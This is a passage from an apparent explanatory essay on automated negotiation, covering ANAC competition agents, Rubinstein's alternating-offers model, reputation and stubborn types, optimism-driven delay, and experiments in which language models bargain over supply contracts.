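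ChargingBoul's rank also depended on which agents it competed against. It came first when the organisers reran the tournament after another team had fixed a bug, but tenth in a later comparison by the developers of a rival agent.

A program called MiCRO takes imitation further than the tactics of the 1990s did. It ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and works down the list. It proposes a new deal only if it has made no more distinct proposals than its opponent. When the counts are equal, MiCRO concedes first, so two copies do not get stuck waiting for each other. Against an opponent that keeps repeating a single offer, it makes two different proposals and then stops conceding. It has no model of the opponent and no concession rate to tune.

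Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) report in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* that MiCRO came ninth of 19 entries in the 2022 competition and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 entries nevertheless found that MiCRO formed the best equilibrium among them. In such an equilibrium, an agent whose opponents use MiCRO cannot do better by switching to another submitted program. This is arguably a more useful test than average score for a company that expects others to copy whatever works. MiCRO's designers concluded that the competition's bargaining problems may be too simple to reward sophisticated strategies.

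With three parties, the designers had to decide whose concessions to match. If two agents each match their more generous opponent, they keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party benefits. The new version therefore matches the least generous opponent. It outperformed the winners of ANAC's three-party contests of 2015, 2017 and 2018.

SAC Agent, one of the two joint winners of the negotiation league in the 2025 competition, used a time-dependent curve and learned how fast to concede through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that it scored 0.399, the same as the other winner, RUFL, which searched through the deals it might still make with later opponents. A separate league simulated a supply chain in which factories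 negotiated with many partners at once. Three programs tied for the win in one of its tracks, including Rchan, which adjusts an aspiration level as it goes and scored 1.0895, and AlmostEqualAgent, which shares the surplus to agree quickly and scored 1.0892. Holding out for more and settling early worked about equally well in that market.

Small test tournaments in spring 2026 compared concession speeds more directly by pitting standard Boulware, constant-rate and conceder programs against one another and one or two other agents. In the nine runs with published scores, the Boulware program beat the constant-rate one eight times and the conceder every time. In the latest run, reported in SCML's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026), the Boulware program averaged 5,075 points out of a possible 10,000, about 5% more than the constant-rate program, but it scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations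 and the full 10,000 in at least another quarter. The runs involved mostly the same four or five programs, so they are much weaker evidence than nine independent tournaments would be.

The 2026 league also gave agents a reason to hide their preferences. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), each pair of agents divided an extra point according to how well each had estimated the other's preferences. Zeuthen's rule would be hard to apply among agents trained to conceal their preferences, because it requires each side to know the other's.

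The competition's default agent finished ahead of the Boulware program in six of the nine spring runs, usually with lower top scores but very few scores of zero. It then played against the programs that teams had built over the season. On the pre-final leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), the default agent was last with 1,245 points, while the top entry had 5,154.

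## Does the more patient agent get the larger share?

A concession curve fixes an agent's offers before the talks begin. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Ariel Rubinstein (1982) worked out what two agents would offer if neither could commit to such a plan and each chose its best move at every step. The agents take turns proposing a split. The other agent either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes its own proposal a round later. There is no deadline, but each round of delay shrinks both payoffs, multiplying agent 1's by its discount factor δ1 and agent 2's by δ2. Both agents know both discount factors.

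### The first offer

The split depends heavily on the rules about who may make offers. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Lecture G-08*, begin with procedures simpler than Rubinstein's game. If the agents can make only one offer, the proposer asks for everything, and the other agent accepts because it gets nothing either way. If they alternate offers for a fixed number of rounds and neither loses anything by waiting, whoever makes the last offer takes everything. Rubinstein's game has no last offer, so the responder can always wait for its own turn to propose, which limits what the proposer can ask for.

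Let x be the share agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share it gets when agent 2 proposes. Agent 1 should offer agent 2 just enough to make refusing no better than accepting. By refusing, agent 2 would get 1 − y a round later, which is worth δ2(1 − y) to it now. So

1 − x = δ2(1 − y).

When agent 2 proposes, it offers agent 1 exactly what agent 1 could get by waiting:

y = δ1x.

Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = δ2 − δ1δ2x, and therefore

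x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

With δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, agent 1's share is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. Agent 1 therefore gets $7,143 of the $10,000 purchasing discount and agent 2 gets $2,857. Agent 2 could refuse and get $3,571 in the next round, but after the delay that is worth 0.8 × $3,571, or the same $2,857.

When the agents are equally patient, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer gets 53% at δ = 0.9 and 67% at δ = 0.5, because the responder has to wait a round if it refuses. Going first can outweigh a small difference in patience. With δ1 = 0.5 and δ2 = 0.6, agent 1 is less patient but gets 57% if it goes first. The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter. If the agents' discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8 per hour and they can exchange offers every second, the more patient agent gets about 68% whoever goes first.

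Agent 2 might threaten to refuse anything below half. Rubinstein excluded empty threats by requiring each agent's strategy to be its best choice after every possible sequence of offers, a condition called *subgame perfection*. To show that only one division meets this condition, Osborne and Rubinstein consider M, the most that agent 1 could get as first proposer in any subgame perfect equilibrium. When agent 2 proposes, agent 1 will accept anything above δ1M, so agent 2 can secure 1 − δ1M. Agent 1 must therefore leave agent 2 at least δ2(1 − δ1M) in the first round, so M ≤ 1 − δ2(1 − δ1M). Solving for M shows that agent 1 can get at most the share in the formula, and the same argument in reverse shows that it cannot get less.

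If both agents are rational and fully informed, agent 1 therefore makes this offer in the first round and agent 2 accepts it. Their patience changes the division but does not delay agreement.

The form of the cost matters too. Rubinstein also considered agents that lose a fixed sum each round, as software might if it paid for every message. Even a small difference in cost then decides which agent gets nearly all the money. If agent 1 proposes first and each round costs it $10 and agent 2 $11, agent 1 gets the whole $10,000. If the costs are swapped, agent 1 gets $10.

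### Why delay returns

Agents seldom know each other's patience. Suppose agent 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and doesn't know whether agent 2's is 0.9 or 0.5. If agent 1 knew that agent 2 was impatient, it could offer $909 of the $10,000. But an impatient agent 2 could refuse and pretend to be patient. If agent 1 believed this, agent 2 would get $5,263 in the next round, which is worth $2,632 to an impatient agent after the delay. Agent 1 therefore has to offer an impatient opponent at least $2,632. A patient opponent would refuse that offer, because waiting is worth $4,737 to it.

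Agent 1 can offer $4,737, which either a patient or an impatient opponent would accept, and keep $5,263. Or it can offer $2,632. An impatient opponent accepts this, leaving agent 1 with $7,368. A patient one refuses, and agent 1 gets $4,737 a round later, which is worth $4,263 now. The low offer is better on average if agent 1 believes the probability that its opponent is impatient is above about 0.32. When a patient agent 2 refuses that offer, agreement is delayed by a round, and agent 1 learns from the delay that its opponent is patient.

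Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied this situation with two possible types of opponent. He proved that the outcome is typically unique within a certain class of equilibria and showed how it depends on the first agent's initial belief.

The value of the deal to each side can also be private. In Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992), a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of the item for sale. Both want to seem to have little to gain, so a trader who really does have little to gain can't prove it by saying so, but can prove it by waiting, because traders with more to gain lose more by waiting.

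At first neither of Cramton's traders makes an offer. The longer the silence lasts, the smaller each believes the gains from trade to be, since a trader with more at stake would already have made an offer. Eventually the less patient trader makes one, which reveals its valuation. The other accepts at once or waits before making a counter-offer, which the first accepts. They need at most two offers, but they may lose a lot of time before making them.

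Suppose the seller has made an offer that a buyer with $10,000 to gain from trade would only just accept. A buyer with $5,000 to gain has to wait long enough to prove it isn't that buyer. By Cramton's formula for this second wait, the deal loses about 46% of its value during that time if δ = 0.9.

Cramton points out that this is only one of a continuum of equilibria in the model. He also describes earlier results in which delay almost vanishes when offers follow one another very quickly and the traders cannot choose to pause. An AI agent can pause, but a few seconds of silence cause its principal almost no loss, so the other side learns very little from the pause.

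### Nine language models and a supply contract

Liang and Xu built patience and private information into their experiments. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment. A unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40. The seller usually starts by assigning each level a probability of one half. Both agents see both discount factors in their prompts.

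Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself, 2,160 times in all. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium from a 2015 model of supply contracts, which they extended to cover negotiations that the buyer opens. In that equilibrium, a buyer who opens reveals its demand and gets a deal in the first round. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts, so negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average across both cases.

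The models reached a deal in 98.9% of cases, and before discounting they captured 95.4% of the attainable surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and the delay cost between 21% and 34% of the surplus, depending on the patience settings:

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Buyer's share in the benchmark | Buyer's share with language models | Rounds taken by the models | Surplus lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
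| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% | 3.39 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% | 3.09 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 2.63 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 2.82 | 30% |

When one agent was much more patient than the other, it got the larger share, though a much smaller one than the benchmark predicts. A moderate difference in patience had almost no effect. The benchmark predicts that lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 would halve its share, but the share hardly changed. People don't follow the theory closely either. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave human players unequal discount factors, found that fairness, learning and rational calculation all affected the outcome, and that players tended to refuse inequitable offers.

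Going first made little difference to the buyers' share, which was 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't, even though the prompts stated that the proposer gets the larger share. The benchmark is also a slightly unfair comparison on this point, because its formulas assume no final round, while the models negotiated with a known limit of ten rounds. With full information and both discount factors at 0.9, reasoning back from the tenth round would give the opener 34% instead of the 53% from the formulas. Each side opened half of the negotiations, so this difference largely cancels out in the averages.

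Private information explains only part of the delay. Sellers who opened asked for 60.5 units on average, about halfway between high and low demand, which left the buyer's type unresolved. But buyers who opened asked for 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so the seller could infer the buyer's type from the first offer. Those negotiations still took 2.97 rounds on average, mostly because the agents kept haggling over the price.

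The models did respond to beliefs, except for Alibaba's, which showed no meaningful response. In negotiations between an impatient buyer and a patient seller, Liang and Xu raised the probability the seller initially assigned to high demand from 0.3 to 0.7. The buyer's average share fell from 44% to 37%, and the talks lasted slightly longer.

### Better models and different providers

Stronger models wrote better contracts but took longer. Before discounting, the flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus, the mid-tier models 96.4% and the older baseline models 91.0%. The flagships averaged 3.25 rounds and the baseline models 2.75. After discounting, the three groups were almost level, with the flagship and baseline models at 65% and the mid-tier models at 68%. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, wrote nearly perfect contracts but took 3.75 rounds and came last, at 51%. When Liang and Xu raised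 the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from low to high, its average fell from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, with no significant change in how the surplus was divided.

The baseline models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their deals, although the prompts forbade it. The mid-tier models did so in 0.6%, and the flagships never did. Nearly all of these mistakes came from the two models that do not reason step by step before answering. One buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units with an expected resale value of about $2,161, and described the offer as slightly profitable.

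When two OpenAI models of different strength bargained with each other, the stronger one did better in either role. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. The stronger seller also held out longer, by 0.43 rounds on average.

A model's strength was a poor predictor of whether it would beat a model from another company. In self-play, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When flagship models from different companies met, swapping roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. It typically opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Gemini's advantage didn't show in self-play because the copy it faced opened just as high.

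The differences between companies persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language cannot fully explain them. The experiments don't show what causes the differences, and Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change as companies update their models.

Patience affected the buyer's share more than the other three factors in Liang and Xu's main analysis, which were the buyer's demand, who opened and how capable the model was. But the four factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that, or about 14% of the total variation. The analysis also left out the provider, which seems to have mattered about as much as patience in self-play. Average buyer shares ranged from 40% to 71% across the patience settings and from 40% to 70% across the providers. In matches between companies, patience mattered more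 than which company's model was the seller.

### Patience as an instruction

In Rubinstein's model, δ describes both how an agent behaves and how much it loses from delay. For AI agents the two can differ, so Liang and Xu distinguish economic patience from strategic patience. *Economic patience* is how much the principal actually loses by waiting. *Strategic patience* is the discount factor in the agent's prompt, which the principal can set freely. They calculated the losses from delay using strategic patience, so companies whose agents finish within a minute may actually lose almost nothing.

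In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a price without giving them discount factors. When both agents knew what the item was worth to each side, the seller's share of the gains stayed roughly constant as its costs changed, as Rubinstein's formula predicts. Telling an agent that it was busy and wanted a quick deal shifted the price and lowered the discount factor inferred from that price. However, the instruction also told the agent to settle for a slightly worse price, so the shift isn't evidence that the model reasoned about what it would lose by waiting.

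To find the best setting, Liang and Xu gave one agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while its opponent stayed at 0.9. They then calculated what each deal was worth at the principal's real patience. The best setting depended on the role and the model:

| Principal's real patience | Role | Best setting, by number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 0.9 for all nine |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 0.9 for four, a lower value for five |
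| 0.7 | Seller | 0.9 for seven, 0.7 for two |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 0.7 for four, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

Sellers mostly did best with the highest patience setting available, whatever their real patience. Liang and Xu recommend an honest setting for a seller whose real patience is 0.9, but they tested nothing above 0.9, so an exaggerated setting might have done better.

Some buyers gained by appearing less patient than they were, which Rubinstein's model does not predict. With a real patience of 0.9, GPT-4o-mini earned $278 more per negotiation when prompted with a patience of 0.7, and GPT-5-mini earned $234 more. These amounts are large relative to the total surplus, which averaged about $1,560. Depending on the language model, the gains came from more frequent deals, better terms or shorter talks.

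The average gain from choosing the best setting for each model and situation was smaller, about $75 for buyers and $18 for sellers when real patience was 0.9. Even these figures are probably too high, because they come from picking the best of three averages, each based on only 15 negotiations, and chance alone would make one of the three look best. A separate statistical test did confirm that the settings affected payoffs.

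### If every agent claims to be patient

All these results come from agents that knew each other's discount factors. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when a principal keeps its agent's patience secret, or when both principals choose their settings strategically.

Rubinstein's formula shows why companies would be tempted to exaggerate their patience. A company with a real patience of 0.7 that makes the first offer to an opponent at 0.9 gets 27% of the surplus. If its agent behaves as though its patience were 0.9, and the opponent knows that it will, the company gets 53%. The opponent has the same incentive to exaggerate. If both agents end up at 0.99, they split the surplus almost equally, however patient the companies really are, and the more patient company loses most of its advantage.

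In theory, this race wastes nothing because the agents still agree at once, but language models do not. When their prompts included discounting, their talks were longest when both agents had a discount factor of 0.9, averaging 3.39 rounds. Without discounting, they averaged 4.02. Suppose each round after the first really reduces the deal's remaining value by 30% for both companies, perhaps because a manager has to approve every offer. A deal reached in 3.39 rounds would then keep roughly 43% of its value, and one reached in 4.02 rounds about 34%. Each company might gain by making its own agent more patient, but both could lose if both do this, as they can with slow concession curves.

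The opponent also has to believe that the agent is patient. The agent's word is not evidence, since an impatient agent could say the same. Instructing the agent to be patient in its prompt is more effective, because the agent may then hold out. But the opponent usually cannot read the prompt, and a principal that gets tired of waiting can rewrite it. A marketplace that ran both agents could reveal their settings and lock them until the talks ended. This would make the instruction credible without revealing how much the principal loses from delay.

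Without such a guarantee, each agent must guess what kind of opponent it faces. In the example with two possible opponents, the impatient agent got $2,632 instead of $909 only because agent 1 could not be sure which one it was facing, while the patient agent had to wait a round to show that it was patient. If an impatient agent loses almost nothing by waiting a round, it can wait too, and a refusal no longer distinguishes the two. An agent could even act as if it would never concede.

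## What happens when each side thinks the other may never give in?

Acting as if one will never concede works only if the other side thinks it may be true. Game theorists model that suspicion with a *stubborn type*, a possible opponent that holds to one demand and accepts nothing less. A flexible agent can gain by imitating such opponents even if they are rare, as long as the other side gives them some prior probability.

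### When only one agent may be stubborn

Suppose agents A and B are dividing the $10,000 purchasing discount. Both know that B is flexible, but B thinks there is a 1% chance that A will always insist on $9,000. Roger Myerson analysed this kind of game in a 1991 textbook. As Abreu and Gul recount in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), he showed that when offers follow one another quickly, B gives A the $9,000 almost at once, even if A is flexible. If each had known that the other was flexible, two equally patient agents would have received about half each under Rubinstein's model. The 1% doubt is therefore worth roughly $4,000 to A, and a smaller doubt would be worth nearly as much if the offers came quickly enough.

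B can't plan to hold out forever. If a flexible A would eventually give in to such a plan, then an A that still hasn't given in must be stubborn, and B should take $1,000 rather than nothing. Suppose instead that B plans to give in after a day. During the last hour, a flexible A won't settle for much less than $9,000, because it will get $9,000 by waiting a little longer. B therefore gains nothing by holding out for that hour and should give in an hour earlier. The same reasoning applies to the hour before that, and so on back to the start.

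### When both may be stubborn

Abreu and Gul assume that each agent may be stubborn. An agent that offers a compromise proves that it is flexible, since a stubborn agent would never do that. The other agent may still be stubborn, and against an opponent known to be flexible it can get its whole demand. A small concession therefore leaves an agent no better off than a complete one. A flexible agent either repeats its opening demand or accepts the other's, so the concession curves no longer descend gradually. Each agent waits for the other to give in, which economists call a *war of attrition*.

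Suppose agent 1 demands a share a₁ and agent 2 demands a share a₂, with a₁ + a₂ greater than 1. Agent 2 can concede now and get 1 − a₁. If its payoffs lose value at a rate r₂ (its impatience), it loses r₂(1 − a₁) per unit of time by waiting. But agent 1 may concede in the meantime, which would raise agent 2's payoff from 1 − a₁ to a₂, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. If agent 1 concedes at a rate h₁, agent 2's expected gain from this is h₁(a₁ + a₂ − 1) per unit of time.

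In equilibrium the cost and the prospect must balance. If waiting were worth more than it cost, a flexible agent 2 would not concede yet, and if it were worth less, agent 2 would concede immediately. Setting the two equal gives

h₁ = r₂(1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Agent 1's rate of concession thus depends on agent 2's impatience and not on its own. Swapping the labels gives agent 2's rate.

Say both agents demand $6,000 of the discount, and delay reduces its value to each company at a rate of 10% a day (r = 0.1). Conceding yields $4,000, so waiting costs about $400 a day. An agent gets $2,000 more if the other concedes first. Each agent must therefore concede at a rate of 400/2,000, or h = 0.2 a day, which is a chance of about 18% on any given day. This is the rate an opponent expects when it cannot tell whether an agent is stubborn or flexible. Stubborn agents never concede, so flexible ones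 have to concede a little faster to make up for them.

### Why the likelier stubborn agent wins

Each day without a concession makes it more probable that an agent is stubborn. If the prior probability is z and the agent hasn't conceded at the very start, the probability after t days is z × e^(ht). Suppose the prior probability is 0.10 for agent 1 and 0.01 for agent 2. At h = 0.2, the probability would reach 1 after 11.5 days for agent 1 and after 23 days for agent 2.

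That cannot be an equilibrium. On day 11.5, a flexible agent 2 would know that agent 1 would never concede, and would give in at once. A flexible agent 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before that day. But then agent 2 would have no reason to wait between that point and day 11.5. Both probabilities must therefore reach 1 on the same day.

For that to happen, agent 2 has to concede at the outset with probability 0.9. If it does not, the probability that it is stubborn rises from 0.01 to 0.01/0.1 = 0.10, the same as agent 1's, and the waiting begins. A flexible agent 1 can expect 0.9 × $6,000 + 0.1 × $4,000 = $5,800, while a flexible agent 2 can expect $4,000. The two flexible agents are equally patient and equally willing to compromise, so the difference in their expected payoffs comes entirely from what each believes about the other.

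Impatience can cancel the advantage of a reputation for stubbornness. If agent 1's payoffs lost value at 20% a day, agent 2 would have to concede at a rate of 0.4 a day to keep agent 1 indifferent between waiting and giving in. The probability that agent 2 is stubborn would then climb twice as fast and reach 1 in 11.5 days, at the same time as agent 1's. Agent 2 would no longer need to concede at the outset, and a flexible agent on either side would expect only $4,000.

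### Why delay remains

When the agents are evenly matched, neither gives in at the start. With priors of 0.10 on both sides and equal impatience, pairs that reach a deal take about 2.4 days on average. In 1% of cases, both agents are stubborn and never agree. Abreu and Gul showed that when both demand a share a, the total loss is more than 2a − 1 of the surplus, which is 20% here. Nearly all of the loss comes from late agreements. When the priors are uneven, at 0.10 and 0.01, the loss is only about 2%, because agent 2 usually gives in immediately.

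If the two sides are exactly alike and can make only these demands, the loss doesn't vanish as stubborn agents become rarer. Even if each side initially put the chance that the other was stubborn at one in a million, they would lose about 20%, because a flexible agent can imitate a stubborn one for much longer before the other side is convinced.

The result changes if agent 2 demands $7,000 while agent 1 still demands $6,000. Agent 1 would now get only $3,000 by conceding, so it loses less by waiting, and agent 2 can concede more slowly. But this means that each day agent 2 holds out is weaker evidence that it is stubborn. To make up for this, it has to give in at the outset with a probability of 68% if both priors are 1%, 90% if they are one in 10,000, and 97% if they are one in a million. When stubbornness is very rare and the two agents are equally patient, the one that demands more almost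 always gives in at the outset.

This gives both agents a reason to moderate their opening demands until those demands are nearly compatible. Abreu and Gul proved that if both can choose from a fine enough range of demands, and stubborn types become rare at similar rates on both sides, the delay disappears. The agents then divide the surplus in inverse proportion to their impatience, so one that is half as impatient as the other gets two thirds. Rubinstein's game gives the same division when offers follow one another rapidly.

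The two theories make different predictions when the agents reply at different speeds. In Rubinstein's game, an agent that takes two seconds over each counter-offer gets only about a third of the surplus if an equally patient opponent takes one second. In Abreu and Gul's theory, the difference in speed doesn't affect the split, provided both agents can make offers often. This is attractive for software agents, whose response times may reflect only the hardware they run on.

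The result requires stubborn types to be completely inflexible. Abreu and Gul give an exception in which the stubborn type asks for a certain share but would accept anything above 80% of it. An opponent can then offer slightly more than 80% of that share, which a stubborn agent accepts and a flexible one may refuse in the hope of a better deal. An agent can now reveal that it is flexible without surrendering, and the details of the bargaining procedure may matter again. A program with a hidden reservation value well below its demand could be closer to this exception than to the main model.

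### People who copy stubborn opponents

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in a series of laboratory experiments that introduced stubborn types among the bargainers. The theory predicts that flexible people will copy the stubborn types' demands, and some did. Others opened with demands compatible with those of the stubborn types, in effect conceding from the start.

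The model predicted the sizes of the effects less well. Participants made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than it predicts. This may be because players in the model have little reason to time their concessions correctly. A flexible agent in the waiting game is indifferent between conceding now and conceding tomorrow, so it loses nothing by holding out too long against an opponent that follows the equilibrium, although both agents lose if both hold out too long. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people imitate stubborn opponents than that they concede at the rate h.

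Imitation also depends on what people know about the other side. Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, in which some pairs knew each other's gender and others did not. Men copied the stubborn types more often than women did when gender was unknown, but the difference disappeared when it was known. Abreu and Gul's formulas would not predict this unless knowing the opponent's gender changes what people expect the opponent to do.

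Stubborn opponents are not just a theoretical device, since *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found language-model negotiators that open high and quit after one counter-offer.

### When both expect to come out ahead

In Abreu and Gul's model, both agents know both priors, so they agree about who has the stronger position. Negotiators often disagree about this. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines what happens when they do and failing to reach a deal can mean war.

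Fearon asks why states fight when both would be better off reaching the same settlement without a war. In his example, two states can divide $100 peacefully or each pay $20 to fight, with the winner taking everything. If each has a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80 and will accept no less in the talks, so no division of $100 can satisfy both. If both instead put their chances at 65%, each wants at least $45, which leaves a narrow range of possible deals. At 75%, each wants at least $55, and no deal is possible. With these costs, the two estimates have to add up to more than 140% before a deal becomes impossible.

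Agents can be optimistic about an outside option, such as a fight, which a party can take without the other's consent. They can also be optimistic about the negotiation itself. Yildiz's *Bargaining without a Common Prior* studies agents who disagree about which of them will make the next offers. Suppose the $10,000 discount loses 30% of its value overnight and expires after tomorrow. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer can take everything, because no more offers will follow. If each agent is sure that it will make that offer, each expects $7,000 in today's terms. Those expectations add up to $14,000, more than the $10,000 available, so the agents cannot agree today.

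It seems to follow that more optimism means more delay, and Yildiz notes that many researchers have drawn this conclusion from similar two-period models of lawsuits. But the result depends on there being only two periods. Let the same discount last for four days, losing 30% of its remaining value each night, and let each agent remain certain throughout that it will make all the remaining offers:

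| Day | What each agent expects from waiting, as a share of that day's discount | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | whoever proposes takes everything |
| 3 | 70% | 140% | no deal |
| 2 | 49% | 98% | deal, with 51% for the proposer |
| 1 | 36% | 71% | deal |

On day 2 both agents know that they won't agree on day 3, so each expects to wait until day 4, when the whole discount will be worth 49% of its day 2 value. The agent that makes the offer on day 2 must leave the other agent 49% and can keep only 51%. Even an agent that is sure on day 1 that it will make that offer therefore doesn't expect much from waiting, and the agents settle at once.

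Yildiz proved that if both agents will remain optimistic for long enough, and neither expects to change its mind, they agree immediately. An agent that expects its opponent to be very stubborn tomorrow can't hope to gain much by waiting. The theorem concerns optimism about shares in a future agreement. Yildiz points out that parties who are optimistic about an outside option may still wait to take it, so the argument doesn't remove the danger in Fearon's example.

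### Waiting for the other side to learn

Optimism causes delay in the longer game when the agents expect to learn. In Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), a randomly chosen agent makes the offer in each round. The agents start with different estimates of the odds and revise them as they see who gets to propose. Each agent believes that the coming rounds will show its estimate is right and that the other will then accept its terms, so waiting seems worthwhile if the other's beliefs are not too firm.

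Suppose each agent starts as if it had already watched ten rounds and made the offer in eight of them. Each therefore puts its own chance of proposing next at 80%. The two estimates add up to 160%, and Yildiz measures optimism by the excess over 100%, which here is 60%, or 0.6. After t rounds of shared experience, the excess has fallen to 6/(10 + t).

With δ = 0.99, Yildiz's formulas imply that the agents settle in some round between the 10th and the 13th, by which time delay has shrunk the surplus by about 10–12%. They know from the start which round they will settle in, whatever happens before then, but they don't know how they will divide the surplus, because that depends on who will have made more of the offers by that round.

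The agents still disagree widely about the odds when they settle. The excess is then between 0.26 and 0.30, and it would take until round 584 to become too small to cause delay whatever the pattern of beliefs. They stop waiting because learning has slowed down. Early on, a single round can noticeably change an agent's estimate, but after twenty or so real and imagined rounds, one more changes it little, so neither agent can hope to persuade the other soon enough to make waiting worthwhile.

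Firmer beliefs can therefore bring a quicker deal. If each agent started as if it had watched 1,000 rounds, again with 80% in its own favour, their initial optimism would still be 0.6, but they would settle immediately. Greater patience can delay a deal. At δ = 0.999, agents with the original ten imagined rounds may wait for up to 66 rounds, though they would lose only about 6% of the surplus. As δ approaches 1, this number of rounds grows without limit while the loss shrinks towards zero.

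### Should rational agents disagree at all?

These models assume that two rational agents can look at the same facts and reach different probabilities. Many game theorists reject this. Fearon cites Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so any difference must come from something only one of them knows. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that if rational agents start from the same prior, they cannot have common knowledge that their estimates of the same event differ. An opponent's confidence is evidence, so a rational agent should revise its own estimate when it learns of it.

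Fearon accepts the argument, so he attributes disagreements caused by the complexity of war to *bounded rationality*, or limited ability to reason. He finds such disagreements entirely plausible, but a strictly rational explanation has to start from private information. It must also explain why the two sides don't share what they know, since sharing it would reveal a deal that both prefer to fighting.

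He answers that each side has a reason to mislead the other. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because Russia would have had reason to say the same even if it did not intend to fight. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warning more believable by mobilising troops, which a less determined state might not risk, but mobilising can also bring war closer.

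Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Their estimated chances of winning added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, but it had no good way to convey this because Russia would have had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of Japan's troops. Fearon also shows that two states can agree on their chances of winning and still fight because one misjudges how much loss the other will bear. Even when neither side has secrets, war can follow if a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain. For example, a rising power may be unable to credibly promise a declining one that it won't exploit its future strength.

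Yildiz defends different priors by arguing that rationality requires an agent to reason consistently from its beliefs, not to start from the same beliefs as everyone else. Two agents that have lived in the same world could still disagree, Yildiz argues, because general experience is so varied that shared evidence need not bring their beliefs together. Yildiz cites a mathematical result showing that beliefs can fail to converge when observations can take infinitely many values. In one narrow negotiation, where the only thing to observe is who makes the next offer, beliefs do converge, and the agents wait because they expect this convergence.

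The reply makes different priors a reasonable modelling assumption, but it doesn't show that they cause many real delays. Surveys and experiments find that optimism is common among negotiators. Yet Yildiz also cites a 1989 study in which Farber and Bazerman concluded that optimism could not explain how often parties settled before going to arbitration.

If the agents disagree because of private information, one that can prove its claims, perhaps by letting a trusted third party inspect its records, may persuade the other. But if they disagree because they have different priors, they can share all their records and still disagree. In that case, announcing that decisive evidence will arrive next week could even delay a deal, because each agent expects the evidence to favour its own side.

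## Do learning agents with slowly falling aspirations come to cooperate?

In the models of reputation and optimism, agents reason about what the other side believes. Many learning programs can't do that, because they observe only their own actions and payoffs. Karandikar and colleagues proved in 1998 that two agents this simple can still learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, without knowing the rules of the game or even that there is another player.

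### Three rules and a theorem

In the model, an agent may switch its action only when its last payoff fell short of its aspiration level. The aspiration level moves toward the agent's payoffs at a speed that depends on the aspiration persistence λ, and occasionally shifts at random.

The random shifts stand for influences from outside the game. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) suggests these could include good or bad experiences elsewhere, or even the weather.

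According to the theorem, both agents cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations adapt slowly enough (λ close to 1) and the random shifts are rare enough.

Napel's explanation of a similar result for a small bargaining game also applies to this one. Without random shifts, the agents eventually repeat one pair of actions forever, and each agent's aspiration settles at its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, they might both cooperate and aspire to 2, or both defect and aspire to 1.

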